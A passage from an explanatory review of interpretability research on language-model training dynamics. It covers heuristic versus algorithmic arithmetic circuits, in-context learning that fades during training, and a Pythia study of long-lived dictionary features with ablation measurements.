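For 47 + 25, one neuron might respond when the sum lies between 65 and 75 and raise the score of every number in that range. Another might respond when the sum ends in 2 and raise the scores of 62, 72 and 82. Neither neuron is enough to single out the answer, but both raise the score of 72. A set of such rules is more general than a table of memorised sums, because each rule covers many problems. It is less reliable than the addition taught at school, because the model will get a problem wrong if too few rules cover it.

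Nikankin and colleagues found that combinations of these rules explained most of the models' accuracy on arithmetic prompts. The rules were already the main source of that accuracy at early training checkpoints. The model did not seem to switch from a proper algorithm to the rules during training, or from the rules to a proper algorithm.

Later studies support parts of this picture and complicate others. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers along parallel paths, one estimating the size of the sum and another working out its last digit exactly. This looks like a small, well-organised set of rules. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) argues that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix and add them by rotation, much like the small network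 trained on addition modulo 113.

The two accounts may describe the same computation at different levels. A neuron that reads a position on a circle with ten steps will respond to numbers with a particular last digit, so on its own it looks like a rule of thumb. Whether there is one algorithm depends on whether the neurons fit together in a regular way, and a list of what each one responds to can't show that.

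Li and Subramani's measurements support this. In Gemma 2 2B, reuse on addition was only 4% for neurons but 41% for features, the largest difference on any task. Different sums therefore use mostly different neurons but share many features. Addition was also the only task whose exclusive heads and MLPs mattered mainly to that task. A behaviour can evidently have its own components in a model even if researchers disagree about whether a single algorithm produces it.

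### In-context learning that fades

Later training can replace a circuit that lowered the loss early on. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh et al., 2023) reported that in-context learning sometimes disappears when training continues. The models learned to label an item that followed a sequence of labelled examples. Each item kept the same label throughout training, so a model could find the answer either from the examples in its input or from the label it had memorized.

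The models first relied on in-context learning, then gradually switched to the labels stored in their weights and did worse on items whose labels could be found only in the input. The training loss kept falling throughout, so this decline could not be detected from it. Stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights, helped in-context learning last longer. Memorised labels displaced a general procedure here, the reverse of what happened during clean-up in the network that learned modular addition.

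In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh and colleagues looked inside such models and found that the strategy that eventually replaces in-context learning is a hybrid, in which the model recalls an item's label from its weights but relies on the correct label also appearing somewhere in the input. This strategy shares parts of its circuit with in-context learning, which could not emerge quickly without it in their setting. The two strategies help each other form and then compete, so treating them as separate modules would be misleading.

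Copying should be harder to displace in ordinary text. A model can memorise the label of an item it sees thousands of times, but new documents keep introducing names and phrases that it can't have stored. That may be why copying persists in language models.

Some forms of in-context learning fade during pretraining. *Dual Process Learning* (Anand et al., 2024) tested language models on arbitrary new tokens, so the models had to rely on the structure of the input rather than on stored information about the tokens. This ability appeared early in pretraining and then quickly disappeared. Models can thus lose this more general ability while still using context for familiar words, so a test that uses only familiar words would miss the loss.

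### A small set of long-lived features

Heads can trade roles while the model's performance stays stable, so a model can keep an ability without keeping the parts that implement it. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) asked whether some parts nevertheless last through nearly all of training.

Researchers studied the Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters at step 0 and six later checkpoints. At four layers of each model, they fitted a separate sparse dictionary to every checkpoint instead of one crosscoder to all. They matched features between neighbouring checkpoints by comparing their activity on the same 20,000 tokens, and accepted a match when the correlation was at least 0.5.

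A feature counted as long-lived if it was stable in at least four of the six later checkpoints. The smaller model had 51 such features and the larger one had 49. By step 1,000, 73% of those in the smaller model and 59% of those in the larger one were already present. About a third were weakly active before training, like some of the features that Ge and colleagues followed.

The definition of a long-lived feature favours features that appear early. The later checkpoints were at steps 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000, so a feature that first appeared after step 40,000 could not qualify. The strictest threshold requires a feature to be present at all six checkpoints. Stecher and colleagues report that all the long-lived features under this threshold were present by step 1,000, but the threshold guarantees this result.

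The removal experiments are more informative. The team removed whole groups of features at all four layers and measured how much the loss rose.

| Features removed | Rise in loss, 160M (nats) | Rise in loss, 410M (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Similarly broad role, shorter-lived | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Narrow | −0.01 | 0.24 |

In the larger model, the long-lived features clearly mattered most. In the smaller one, the uncertainty ranges for long-lived features (0.51 to 1.26 nats) and shorter-lived features (0.27 to 0.90 nats) overlap. Removing features one at a time showed no difference between broad and narrow features. A difference appeared only when the team removed many together, perhaps because other features can make up for the loss of one.

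Nearly all the measured importance of the smaller model's 51 long-lived features came from the 19 that a language model could not easily describe. Removing these 19 raised the loss by 0.91 nats, though this estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 0.06 to 2.55. Removing the other 32, which have clear descriptions and include markers that open a sentence and particular word endings, raised it by 0.001. Many of the 19 respond to encoding errors, fragments of Chinese characters or separators in web pages, rather than to grammar or meaning.

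At step 1,000, the long-lived features already responded to much the same tokens as at the end of training, but the directions they wrote to were little closer to their final directions than random ones would be. Putting the step-1,000 directions back into the finished dictionaries raised the loss by 0.96 nats in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger, slightly more than removing the features altogether.

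The same early activity patterns predict which features will last, though not well enough to identify them individually. Given one feature that would become long-lived and one that wouldn't, a simple classifier ranked the long-lived one higher about 80% of the time. But long-lived features are rare, and only 4 of the 37 features it ranked highest in the smaller model became long-lived, compared with less than one expected by chance. Broad features were the most likely to last. In that model, 43% of the features with the most varied activity at step 1,000 survived to the end, compared with 0.6% of those with the least varied.

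The team repeated the analysis with three more random seeds for the smaller model and two for the larger. The number of long-lived features varied by at most 12%, and in the larger model these features mattered more than the shorter-lived ones with every seed.

When a feature disappears from the dictionary, the model may not have lost what the feature described. In the last layer of the smaller model, the number of active features fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000. The model evidently still had what it needed to predict text, because its loss kept improving. The layer's activity had collapsed into a small number of dimensions, and the dictionary no longer described it. By the end of training, replacing the layer's activity with the dictionary's reconstruction did more harm than replacing it with a constant average. Training the dictionary on ten times as much data barely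 helped.
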